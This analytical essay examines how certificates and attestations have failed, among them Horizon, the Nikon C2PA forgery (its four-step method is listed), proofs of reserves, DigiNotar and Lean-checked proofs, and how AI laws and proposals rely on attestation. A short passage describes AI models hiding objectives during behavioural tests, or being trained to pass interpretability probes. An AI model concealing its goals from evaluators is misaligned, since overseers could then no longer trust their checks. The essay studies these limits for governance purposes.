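Duflo and colleagues could catch Gujarat's auditors reporting false readings because engineers measured the same chimneys again. Most institutions that accept a certificate or a computer record never repeat the measurement, and they discover they were misled only when a case goes badly wrong. Courts, regulators and journalists have documented some of these cases in detail. Most don't involve AI, but unlike averages, they show at what point people stopped asking questions.

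### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from a computer that was not working properly.

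Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have held. When a branch held less, the Post Office's investigators inferred that the missing money had existed and that the subpostmaster had taken it. Fujitsu put digital seals on its archive of transactions so that staff who retrieved records for a trial could show that nobody had altered them in storage. The seals could not reveal errors made before the records were stored, such as a payment that a bug had entered twice.

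English law made the inference easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer document out of court unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had complained that prosecutions might fail on such technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal. Since the repeal took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

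A defendant can shift the burden back to the prosecution by showing that the software may have been faulty. But the Bentham's Gaze article *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* points out that the presumption is hard on people who dispute computer evidence. Subpostmasters could see that their books didn't balance, but only Fujitsu and the Post Office could see the list of known bugs. In 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, although her lawyers had challenged the Horizon software and repeatedly asked for more of its data.

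Judges could also have asked more questions. Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, who used an earlier Post Office program called Capture. He said she explained to a judge why she thought the computer was wrong, and the judge dismissed the idea without considering it (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

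The error surfaced mainly because 555 claimants sued the Post Office together and could afford experts. In 2019 the High Court held that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

People disagree about how much of this was the presumption's fault. In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It has also argued that changing the presumption would not have helped.

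Beamish described a postmistress from Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 still required evidence that a computer was working properly. She received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026. Section 69 had never been much of an obstacle, because courts accepted fairly thin evidence. In a shoplifting case in the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the tills had given no trouble. Someone who uses a system every day can honestly say that it seems fine and know nothing about its bugs. In some of the later trials, Fujitsu employees testified that Horizon was reliable, so the prosecution didn't always rely on the presumption that computers work properly.

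The presumption and the concealment reinforced each other. A presumption that a system works lets a prosecutor stay silent about it, but without one the prosecutor must find someone willing to swear that it works and face questions about known faults. The presumption probably made wrongful convictions easier to obtain, but nobody can say how many section 69 would have prevented. A duty to disclose the list of known faults might have prevented more than either rule.

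Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, then withdrew the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she tried a milder version, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, that nobody could reasonably challenge, or that the court found reasonably reliable. She withdrew that too, after the minister indicated she would rather change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner, thought the minister's approach might be right but said it left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

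Successive governments have objected that almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, so a duty to prove its reliability would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that the prevalence of such evidence is a reason not to leave it above the law. The minister's own research partly supports her. According to Arbuthnot, it found that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and neither country's courts have come to a standstill. India, also on the minister's list, requires a certificate that includes a hash of the file. A faulty Horizon printout would have passed that test, because its errors did not come from tampering with the file.

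The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show the same worry about delay. The committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, and approved draft changes to the hearsay rules for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. But the committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, leave the hearsay rules as they were, and the presumption remains more than two years after Parliament quashed the convictions.

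### A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts. It would exclude digital photographs because, in its view, a camera only captures them. A Nikon camera released with signing software in 2025 shows that generated and captured evidence are hard to distinguish.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon said the service was mainly for "media organizations and creators who require a high level of trustworthiness". The signature attested that a particular camera had produced the file, and a picture editor would naturally infer from it that the scene had been in front of the lens.

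About a week later, Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, showed that it need not have been. The camera can blend several exposures into one picture, and it lets the photographer choose an existing raw file as the first exposure. Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary* explains that the camera did not check whether that file was authentic. So the trick was:

1. Convert an AI-generated image into a raw file that the camera will open.
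2. Select this file as the first exposure.
3. Take a second exposure that adds almost nothing to it.
4. Let the camera blend the two and sign the result.

The camera had produced the file, so the hash matched and the signature was valid. No one had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. The flaw resembles those that Chaliasos and colleagues found in zero-knowledge circuits, where one part of a system relies on another for a check that neither performs.

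Nikon's testers could have caught the flaw by checking which images could reach the signing step without passing through the sensor. An editor could have asked for the frames taken just before and after, or called the photographer. Readers can't do either, and participants in experiments on provenance labels often confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture.

The error surfaced quickly because anyone who bought the camera could experiment with it. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) gives its price as $2,697. Subpostmasters used Horizon every day for years but could not feed it test cases and see how it processed them.

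Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Nikon had little choice but to revoke honest photographers' certificates along with those of forgers, because the signatures did not distinguish real photographs from blended fakes.

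Revocation works only if the software that checks a picture also checks whether its certificate has been revoked. Some checking sites kept accepting the fakes, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that a complete fix requires changes to the checking tools, which Nikon does not control. In its suspension notice, Nikon gave no date for the service's return but promised an update once the corrections were complete. An editor should ignore any Z6III credential from before the suspension, even if a website shows it as valid.

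### Proofs of reserves after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after using billions of dollars of its customers' deposits for other purposes. Customers of other exchanges began to wonder whether their money was still there, and several exchanges responded by publishing a "proof of reserves". The usual method is a hash tree:

1. The exchange makes an entry for each customer, containing a hashed identifier and the customer's balance.
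2. It joins the entries in pairs. Each pair gets a new entry with the sum of the two balances and a hash of both.
3. It repeats this until a single entry, the root, is left. The root's balance is the total that the exchange admits to owing.
4. It publishes the root and gives each customer the few entries needed to recompute the path from that customer's balance to the root. With a million customers, the path has about 20 steps.
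5. It shows that it controls enough coins to cover the total, for example by signing a message with the keys that can spend them.

A valid proof attests that, at one moment, the exchange controlled at least as many coins as it owed to the customers in the tree. Customers want to know whether the exchange can pay everybody, which also depends on debts outside the tree. Here is an invented exchange, with amounts in bitcoin:

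| | In the proof | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Coins the exchange controls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Owed to customers in the tree | 950 | 950 |
| Owed to customers left out of the tree | not shown | 100 |
| Owed to a trading firm that lent it coins | not shown | 200 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +50 | −250 |

The exchange can advertise that it holds 105% of what it owes. If the trading firm takes back its 200 coins first, the remaining 800 cover only about 76% of the 1,050 owed to customers. The exchange might also have borrowed those 200 coins the day before the proof and returned them the day after.

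Customers who have been left out can notice only if they check. Suppose 1% of customers do. If the missing 100 bitcoin belong to 100 different people, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds out. If the bitcoin belong to five large customers who are just as likely to check as the rest, the chance is about 5%. The trading firm has no account in the tree, so it has nothing to check.

An exchange can also lower the total by inventing a customer with a negative balance. This is plausible, since FTX's software had a special setting that let its sister firm, Alameda Research, run a huge negative balance. In November 2022 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described how an exchange could prove in zero knowledge that no balance in its tree was below zero, and the exchange Binance adopted such proofs the following year. No similar cryptographic method can prove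 that a list of debts is complete, since a loan agreement may exist only on paper in a lawyer's office.

Even a simple proof of reserves might have exposed FTX. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, told the court in 2024 that its main exchange had 105 bitcoin left, while customers were entitled to nearly 100,000. To pass a test with those holdings, FTX would have had to borrow almost all of the missing coins or leave almost all of its bitcoin customers out of the tree of customer balances. A proof of reserves is therefore a decent defence against an exchange that has spent its customers' money, but it does little to reveal hidden debts.

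In December 2022, the accounting firm Mazars published a report on Binance's bitcoin. Binance had agreed the procedures, and Mazars reported the results without giving an opinion. Mazars found that Binance's bitcoin covered 97% of what it owed customers, or 101% after adjusting for coins it had lent to them. Within days, Mazars stopped this work for all its crypto clients, citing "concerns regarding the way these reports are understood by the public". It did not withdraw its numbers, but it evidently thought that people were treating them as proof of solvency.

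In March 2023, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also warned investors that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and provide no meaningful assurance. It noted that the reports don't cover all of an exchange's liabilities, that the exchange may have borrowed the assets, and that nothing stops it from spending them the next day. An audit is slower and involves more judgement, because the auditor writes to banks and lenders and looks for debts that the company has not mentioned. Exchanges still publish proofs of reserves and have improved the cryptography, which was already the strongest part of the check.

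### The allegations against Delve

Companies that buy software often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on the seller's security controls. The firm might attest that every three months the seller reviews who has access to customers' data. The buyer infers that its data will be safe. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that it promises will get companies through the SOC 2 process quickly.

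In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to have worked for one of Delve's customers, accused Delve of selling "fake compliance". The writer alleged that Delve had supplied evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place and drafted the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined anything, and that the auditors had simply signed them.

Delve denied this. It said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that what the writer called fabricated evidence was templates for customers to adapt. In April, its chief executive conceded that the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards, and Delve offered its customers new audits. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve that month. None of these statements is a finding by a court or regulator, and the chief executive's concession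 was not an admission of fabrication.

Even if Delve's defence is entirely correct, it places responsibility for the reports on auditors whom a typical buyer knows only by the name on the cover. A digital signature would not have helped, because nobody disputes that the auditors signed the reports. A buyer could have asked for the minutes of one board meeting or the results of one test, but buyers ask for a SOC 2 report largely to avoid making such checks themselves.

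DeepDelver also claimed that hundreds of leaked reports on different companies had almost identical wording. Some shared wording is normal in such documents, but if the similarity went further, no buyer could have noticed, because each had only one report. If the reports had been public, someone could have compared them years earlier. The web's certificate system moved toward public disclosure after a disaster of its own.

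### Web certificates after DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Browsers accepted them because the signatures were genuine. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran, and the security firm Fox-IT traced its use to about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all Iranian.

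DigiNotar had passed its audits, but Fox-IT found weak passwords, unpatched software and no antivirus protection on the servers it examined. DigiNotar discovered the break-in during July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. The attack became public in late August because a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a strange warning in Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built into it a list of the keys that Google's own sites were allowed to use, a check that did not depend on DigiNotar.

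The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites and at first vouched for them, but withdrew that assurance within days. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Chrome has required new certificates to appear in these logs since 2018. Each log is a hash tree, much like the one in a proof of reserves, and anyone can check that its operator has not removed or changed an old entry. An entry shows only that a certificate exists, so the domain's owner, who knows which certificates were ordered, has to judge whether it should.

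This division of labour has caught mistakes. In 2015 Google discovered from the logs that a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec described them as tests. Further enquiries found many more irregularities, and by October 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether.

Browser makers have also expelled authorities without waiting for an attack. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, another large authority, because of a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises. Entrust's signatures were still valid and it still had its audit reports, but Google based its decision on whether the company was still competent, which is close to what O'Neill means by placing trust well.

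Public logs only help if someone checks them, though. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service from the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs a monitoring service for such logs, but it did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. The damage was limited because Chrome and Firefox had never trusted Fina, although Microsoft did.

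The browser makers can keep using their judgement partly because their position is unusually strong. A handful of companies decide which certificate authorities nearly everyone's computer will trust, they employ specialists to follow the subject, and an authority they reject loses most of its business. A hospital that buys an AI system can't expel a chip maker or a testing company. A large public purchaser or a regulator might be able to, if it accepted the disruption.

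### Machine-checked mathematics

Unlike any other group of relying parties, mathematicians now have a checker they have good reason to trust almost completely. The checker is Lean, the language FlashProve also used, and it can confirm proofs far too long for anyone to read.

Lean verifies that a formal statement follows from the accepted axioms. People want to know whether a claim in ordinary mathematical language is true, so somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is a statement from 1859 about where the zeta function, ζ, equals zero. The version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, is a few lines long. In words, it states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

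The condition that s is not 1 doesn't appear in most textbooks. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there. A mathematician who reads the statement has to understand why the condition is harmless and then trace the definition of ζ back to something familiar. This takes some care, but it can be done in an afternoon, and the mathematician doesn't need to read any proof of the statement, however long it is.

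Someone has to check formal statements because they can be wrong. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 on a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof. Mathematicians then noticed that the statement was a much easier version of the problem, because Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed it. The proof was valid, but the harder problem remained open. Readers found the mismatch quickly because the statement was short and public and some of them knew the older papers.

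Mathematicians can focus their judgement on the statement because they largely agree on their definitions. People who evaluate AI models have no such agreement on how to define safety.

Mathematicians and computer scientists also want more from a paper than correctness. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has concluded that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 conference, it therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

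This keeps a role for judgement that a proof of correctness might otherwise have replaced. The video is a proxy, and an author could rehearse a good explanation of a paper that a machine wrote. But the video is harder to fake than a PDF, and publicity may make people reluctant to put their names to work they can't defend. The public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. There might have been more without the rules, so the number alone doesn't show whether they are working.

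### What these cases cannot show about frequency

Viscount Camrose, then a minister, told the House of Lords in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and Kidron quoted him in the debate of February 2026. The 900 or so Horizon convictions are appalling, but they don't show how often computer evidence leads to wrongful convictions. Nobody knows how many other convictions rest on faulty software, or how often a court questioned a printout sensibly and reached the right answer.

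Each of the failures is famous because it was large or because the person who found it was persistent. Misplaced reliance that cost a firm a few thousand pounds would rarely lead to a court judgment or a news story, and neither would a certificate that worked as intended. The sample therefore lacks small failures and ordinary successes, and readers cannot tell from the cases alone which group is larger.

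The better-handled cases are no more representative. Symantec and Entrust are well known because Google announced its decisions about them. A certificate authority that issued a few bad certificates before Certificate Transparency logs existed, and wasn't caught, is missing from the record.

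## What AI rules and proposals ask attestations to do

Legal texts show where lawmakers have decided in advance how much a certificate will count. Nearly all certification in current AI law is ordinary paperwork, in which a company or outside body signs a document after some kind of review. Cryptographic attestation appears mainly in proposals.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems. The dates for the newest American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

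| Rule | What someone has to state | What follows | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements | If the system meets an approved standard, authorities have to disprove conformity | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| EU AI Act, marking | The provider marks output as AI-generated | Fines for unmarked output | In force |
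| California SB 53 | The developer publishes a safety framework and reports on its models | Fines for violations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor examines the developer every year | The developer's own account is no longer the only one | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

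### The EU's presumption of conformity

The AI Act places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The requirements cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight in fairly general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting technical standards that spell them out. A system that meets one of these standards gets a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes it meets the corresponding requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity.

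The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). The Commission's main reason for the rule is legal certainty, which is a real benefit, especially for a small company that can't afford to argue in court about what an appropriate level of accuracy is.

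American officials instead put the burden of proof on companies. The telecommunications agency NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) holds that they should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, for as long as the systems are in use. A European provider must also first show that its system meets the standard. The two approaches differ when someone suspects that a system that meets the standard is nonetheless inaccurate, because NTIA would still have the company prove its claims.

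A presumption also makes a standard valuable to providers who think it is a poor one, much as American capital rules, until section 939A, kept AAA ratings valuable to banks that doubted them. The Act contains several presumptions. The European Commission's *Article 41* page describes the same one for systems that follow "common specifications", which the Commission itself can adopt. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, a compliance vendor's summary, describes another, under which the law presumes that systems with an EU cybersecurity certificate meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 32* page, the outside bodies that assess AI systems can also be presumed fit to do so. The law could therefore presume both that a hospital's AI system complies and that the body that assessed it is competent.

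Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider of high-risk biometric software, such as a face recognition system, normally needs an outside body to assess it. If the provider has fully applied the relevant standards, it may do the assessment itself. Self-assessment is already the rule for the other high-risk uses on the Act's main list. Letting a standard replace the outside assessment comes close to substituting it for judgement, though the provider must still assess its own system.

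The Act lets authorities act against a dangerous system even if it has a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, an authority that finds that a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must make the operator remove the danger. Authorities also evaluate systems that present a risk and can have them withdrawn or recalled, according to the Commission's *Article 79* page. But they have to notice the danger first, and if software ranks older applicants lower without any obvious sign, they may never have a reason to check it.

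Nobody knows yet how this will work in practice. The high-risk requirements do not apply for another year, and the Commission did not expect the first standards until 2026, and its own review will follow them.

### Marks on AI-generated content

The duty to mark AI output is the only rule in the table that cryptography may help companies meet. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata and cryptographic methods among the possible techniques. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) notes that the duty has covered new systems since 2 August and that the grace period for older ones expired on 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

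The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code with practical steps. Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity, which the Commission reserves for standards. But the law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, so following it may have some of the same effect.

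The mark does not legally establish whether the accompanying claim is true, so readers still have to judge that. But the duty will change what a missing mark means. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 images in circulation come from AI. If the tools that made them mark 20% of them, 240 of the 940 unmarked images are AI-generated, or about one in four. If the tools mark 90%, only 30 of the 730 unmarked images are AI-generated, or about one in 24. People would then be right to find a missing mark more reassuring, and whoever made those 30 images would benefit from that trust. Those images are probably the ones to worry about, because a forger has the most reason to remove a mark or use a tool that never adds one.

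### American state laws

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report on their models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Each developer assesses its own models, and no outside body has to confirm the result.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk from the earlier SB 1047 but dropped its means of verifying them, such as safety determinations by third parties. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer is therefore liable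 if it lies in a published report, and publishing one creates no presumption that its model is safe.

New York's law works in a similar way. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits, but their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who confirms that a developer followed its own safety framework hasn't shown that the framework is any good. The audits' value will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as the Gujarat reforms showed.

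### A review of 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu's criticism of SB 53 is part of a review of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary codes. They call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproducibly check it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. Such a claim may well be true. "Fragile assurance" is their name for cases in which the evidence does not support the claim made for it. They coded each instrument in four steps:

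1. They noted what it requires companies to document, test or produce.
2. They worked out what would have to be true of the model for that requirement to make sense.
3. They noted what evidence the instrument accepts.
4. They judged how much access to the model that evidence presupposes. Their scale runs from putting questions to the model, through reading documents about it and seeing some of its internals, to full access and finally inspection by the state.

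The "audit gap" is the difference between the access the evidence requires and the access outside evaluators routinely get. Green means no gap, amber means special access arrangements could close it, and red means the necessary access is not in wide use. Three entries in the paper's table are red: the AI Act's high-risk rules, SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Sixteen are amber, and a UN resolution has no colour. The paper reports four red rows, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. Only Singapore's AI Verify toolkit is partly green, because it tests specific things, such as bias on defined measures, that outsiders can retest.

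The review is a useful guide to what evidence governments accept, but I would not put much weight on the number of red entries. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have the same access code, yet SB 53 is red and the AI Act's rules are amber. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu read it as requiring claims that a model has no hidden objectives. The law actually requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which is much easier to do truthfully. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many of these instruments may deliberately require a sound process rather than proof of an outcome. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts, and although they tested how far the result depends on disputed codings, they report no measure of agreement between coders.

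### What attesting the tests would repair

Most of the testing evidence in these instruments is behavioural, meaning evaluators give a model tasks and look at what it does. Attesting the tests, as in Attestable Audits, would make some claims more reliable, because outsiders could check that the reported scores are real. That would be quite valuable for claims that behavioural tests can support. According to Seth and Sankarapu, these include measured bias and the presence of a dangerous capability.

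Cryptographic proof that a test took place would do very little to support a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because it doesn't make the test any better at detecting one. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. Suppose that models without a hidden objective always pass. If models with one always pass too, a pass leaves the odds that a model has none unchanged. If a fifth of the models with one fail, a pass multiplies those odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

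Seth and Sankarapu therefore propose attesting a different kind of evidence. For example, a developer claiming that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons would support the claim with a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity), an experiment that disables the parts thought to cause refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat these tests inside a trusted execution environment, apply minimum thresholds that the developer can't lower, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They suggest that by 2028 a machine-readable certificate from such an audit could accompany a filing under the AI Act.

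This would be a better use of attestation, at least for models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They consider the full procedure currently infeasible for the largest models. They also warn that developers could train a model to produce good probe results, and that people might start to treat a reproduced probe result as verification of the property itself. Officials who process machine-readable certificates all day seem particularly likely to make that mistake.

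### Signed risk manifests

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI systems carry a signed, machine-readable "risk manifest", like a nutrition label, with figures on bias, energy use and the origin of the data. A company that sells in several countries has to document the same system differently for each. With a common format, it could document the system once, and each government could apply its own limits to the same figures. Wasi and colleagues expect this to help small firms especially. Their plan could start without a treaty. Government buyers would demand manifests first, cloud companies would build them into their services, and a standards body might ratify the format years later.

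They distinguish integrity, which a signature protects, from truthfulness, which it doesn't, because the developer may have chosen a flattering test. To deal with this, they want independent auditors to rerun the tests on the same data, identified by a hash. That would expose invented scores, but not badly chosen data or a model trained on the test cases, like the insurer's model that Luck and colleagues built. They also suggest in an appendix that auditors' signatures could allow cross-checking without full reruns, which would be cheaper but would leave the buyer trusting the auditor.

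The worked example is a program that ranks CVs for use in the EU, the United States and Bangladesh, but all 50,000 of its test cases come from the EU. An employer in Dhaka who checked the signature would find it valid, even though the manifest contains no test on Bangladeshi applicants. The lowest selection rate for any age group is 82% of the highest, just above the manifest's threshold of 80%, so a slightly different mix of applicants might push it below.

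From the file, a careful buyer could see the mismatch between where the program was tested and where it will be used. But Wasi and colleagues want to turn compliance from "a manual, interpretative process into an auditable and automatable workflow", and spotting this mismatch requires interpretation unless somebody writes a rule for it. Automation could help by applying such a rule to every manifest, but it would miss any problem that nobody had anticipated.

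### Receipts for AI decisions

Several people have proposed formats for signed receipts as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that carry no endorsement. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) describes a receipt from a system that decides whether to pass a request on to a language model. The operator signs the receipt, which contains a hash of the request, the model's name, the outcome and the time. Chueayen proposes this because, when someone disputes a decision, the party under question is often the one that kept the record, as the subpostmasters found with Horizon.

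The draft is unusually frank about what a valid receipt leaves open:

- The operator chooses the timestamp, so showing when the receipt existed takes a public log or an outside witness.
- Showing that the named model ran takes hardware attestation. (Chueayen points to a related draft that ties receipts to trusted execution environments.)
- Showing that the operator left out no other decisions takes a record that the operator doesn't produce.
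- If someone steals the key later, old receipts become doubtful, and the format cannot tell genuine ones from forgeries.
- Whether the decision was correct is, in Chueayen's words, "outside any evidence format".

A manager who receives such a receipt will probably never read the draft, though, and could misunderstand some of the receipt's terms. The outcome "PASSED", which older systems use, means only that the request went on to the model. In the sample receipt, the outcome is "ALLOWED", but this is not a safety approval, since the only policy applied is called "budget_guard", presumably a spending limit.

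### Proofs in place of auditors

Much of the demand for such records comes from the use of AI agents, which act too fast for people to review everything they do. In a commentary for the Technology Innovation Institute, its chief executive, Aaraj (2026), points out that no company can have a person review every action and still get the productivity it wanted. For example, an agent might update suppliers' records and route payments. Company policy may limit the agent to approved records, but the policy is not evidence that the agent complied, and ordinary logs are often incomplete. Aaraj would use attestation alongside existing controls and keep human review for sensitive moments.

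Aaraj wants the company to be able to show which model ran, what data it reached, and whether it obtained the required approvals. An attestation can establish facts like these, but not whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. The company still needs a person or another check for that.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre, hypothesises that cryptographic proofs would let AI agents reach agreements that people, or AI without cryptography, could not. It announced itself on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a government agency that funds speculative research. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent negotiating with the agent of an unknown supplier. The supplier claims to meet the specification, to have a low carbon footprint and to be financially stable, but its records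 are confidential. Human auditors now check such claims, which CCTI considers too slow and expensive for agents negotiating at scale. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* makes the economic case, arguing that a "trust overhead" makes dealings slower and costlier or prevents them altogether.

The supplier's three claims differ in how hard they are to prove. Signed readings from measuring machines could provide much of the evidence that parts meet a specification, and the buyer can measure a sample. A carbon footprint depends on which emissions the supplier counts, so the proof would be only as good as the accounting rule. Financial stability is the hardest to prove, because the supplier could leave out debts, as an exchange can in a proof of reserves. If agents could settle the claim about parts with little effort, auditors would have more time to examine the supplier's finances.

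CCTI's hypothesis concerns whether agents reach agreement, but agents could also agree more often by accepting bad suppliers. Comparing how many bad suppliers they accept with proofs and with a human audit would be more informative. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes competitions for teams of agents in digital and physical settings, and these would be a good place to test this.

### Verifying international agreements

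States that agreed to limit AI development would have to check each other's compliance, but few would let a rival inspect their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches, including security features in AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. The paper combines several largely independent methods so that one failure would not defeat the whole scheme, and notes that much of the technology does not exist yet.

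In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues for attestation in chips on the grounds that restricting access to AI models drives people to channels that nobody can monitor and leaves poorer countries dependent on foreign providers. Gomes argues that chips that attest to how people use them would let models spread widely with some safeguards. Gomes also proposes an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and concludes that hardware, software, institutions and legal liability must work together because none of them covers every threat.

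Chip attestations show only what declared chips did. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who check the signed logs of 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If the state instead uses 1,000 chips in an undeclared building, the chance is zero, even though every log is valid. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq, where before 1991 they regularly accounted for the declared material while the government ran a secret weapons programme. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

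Undeclared chips are a realistic possibility. Gomes cites a 2025 US case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 if each cost about $30,000. Finding such chips takes customs records, intelligence work and informants.

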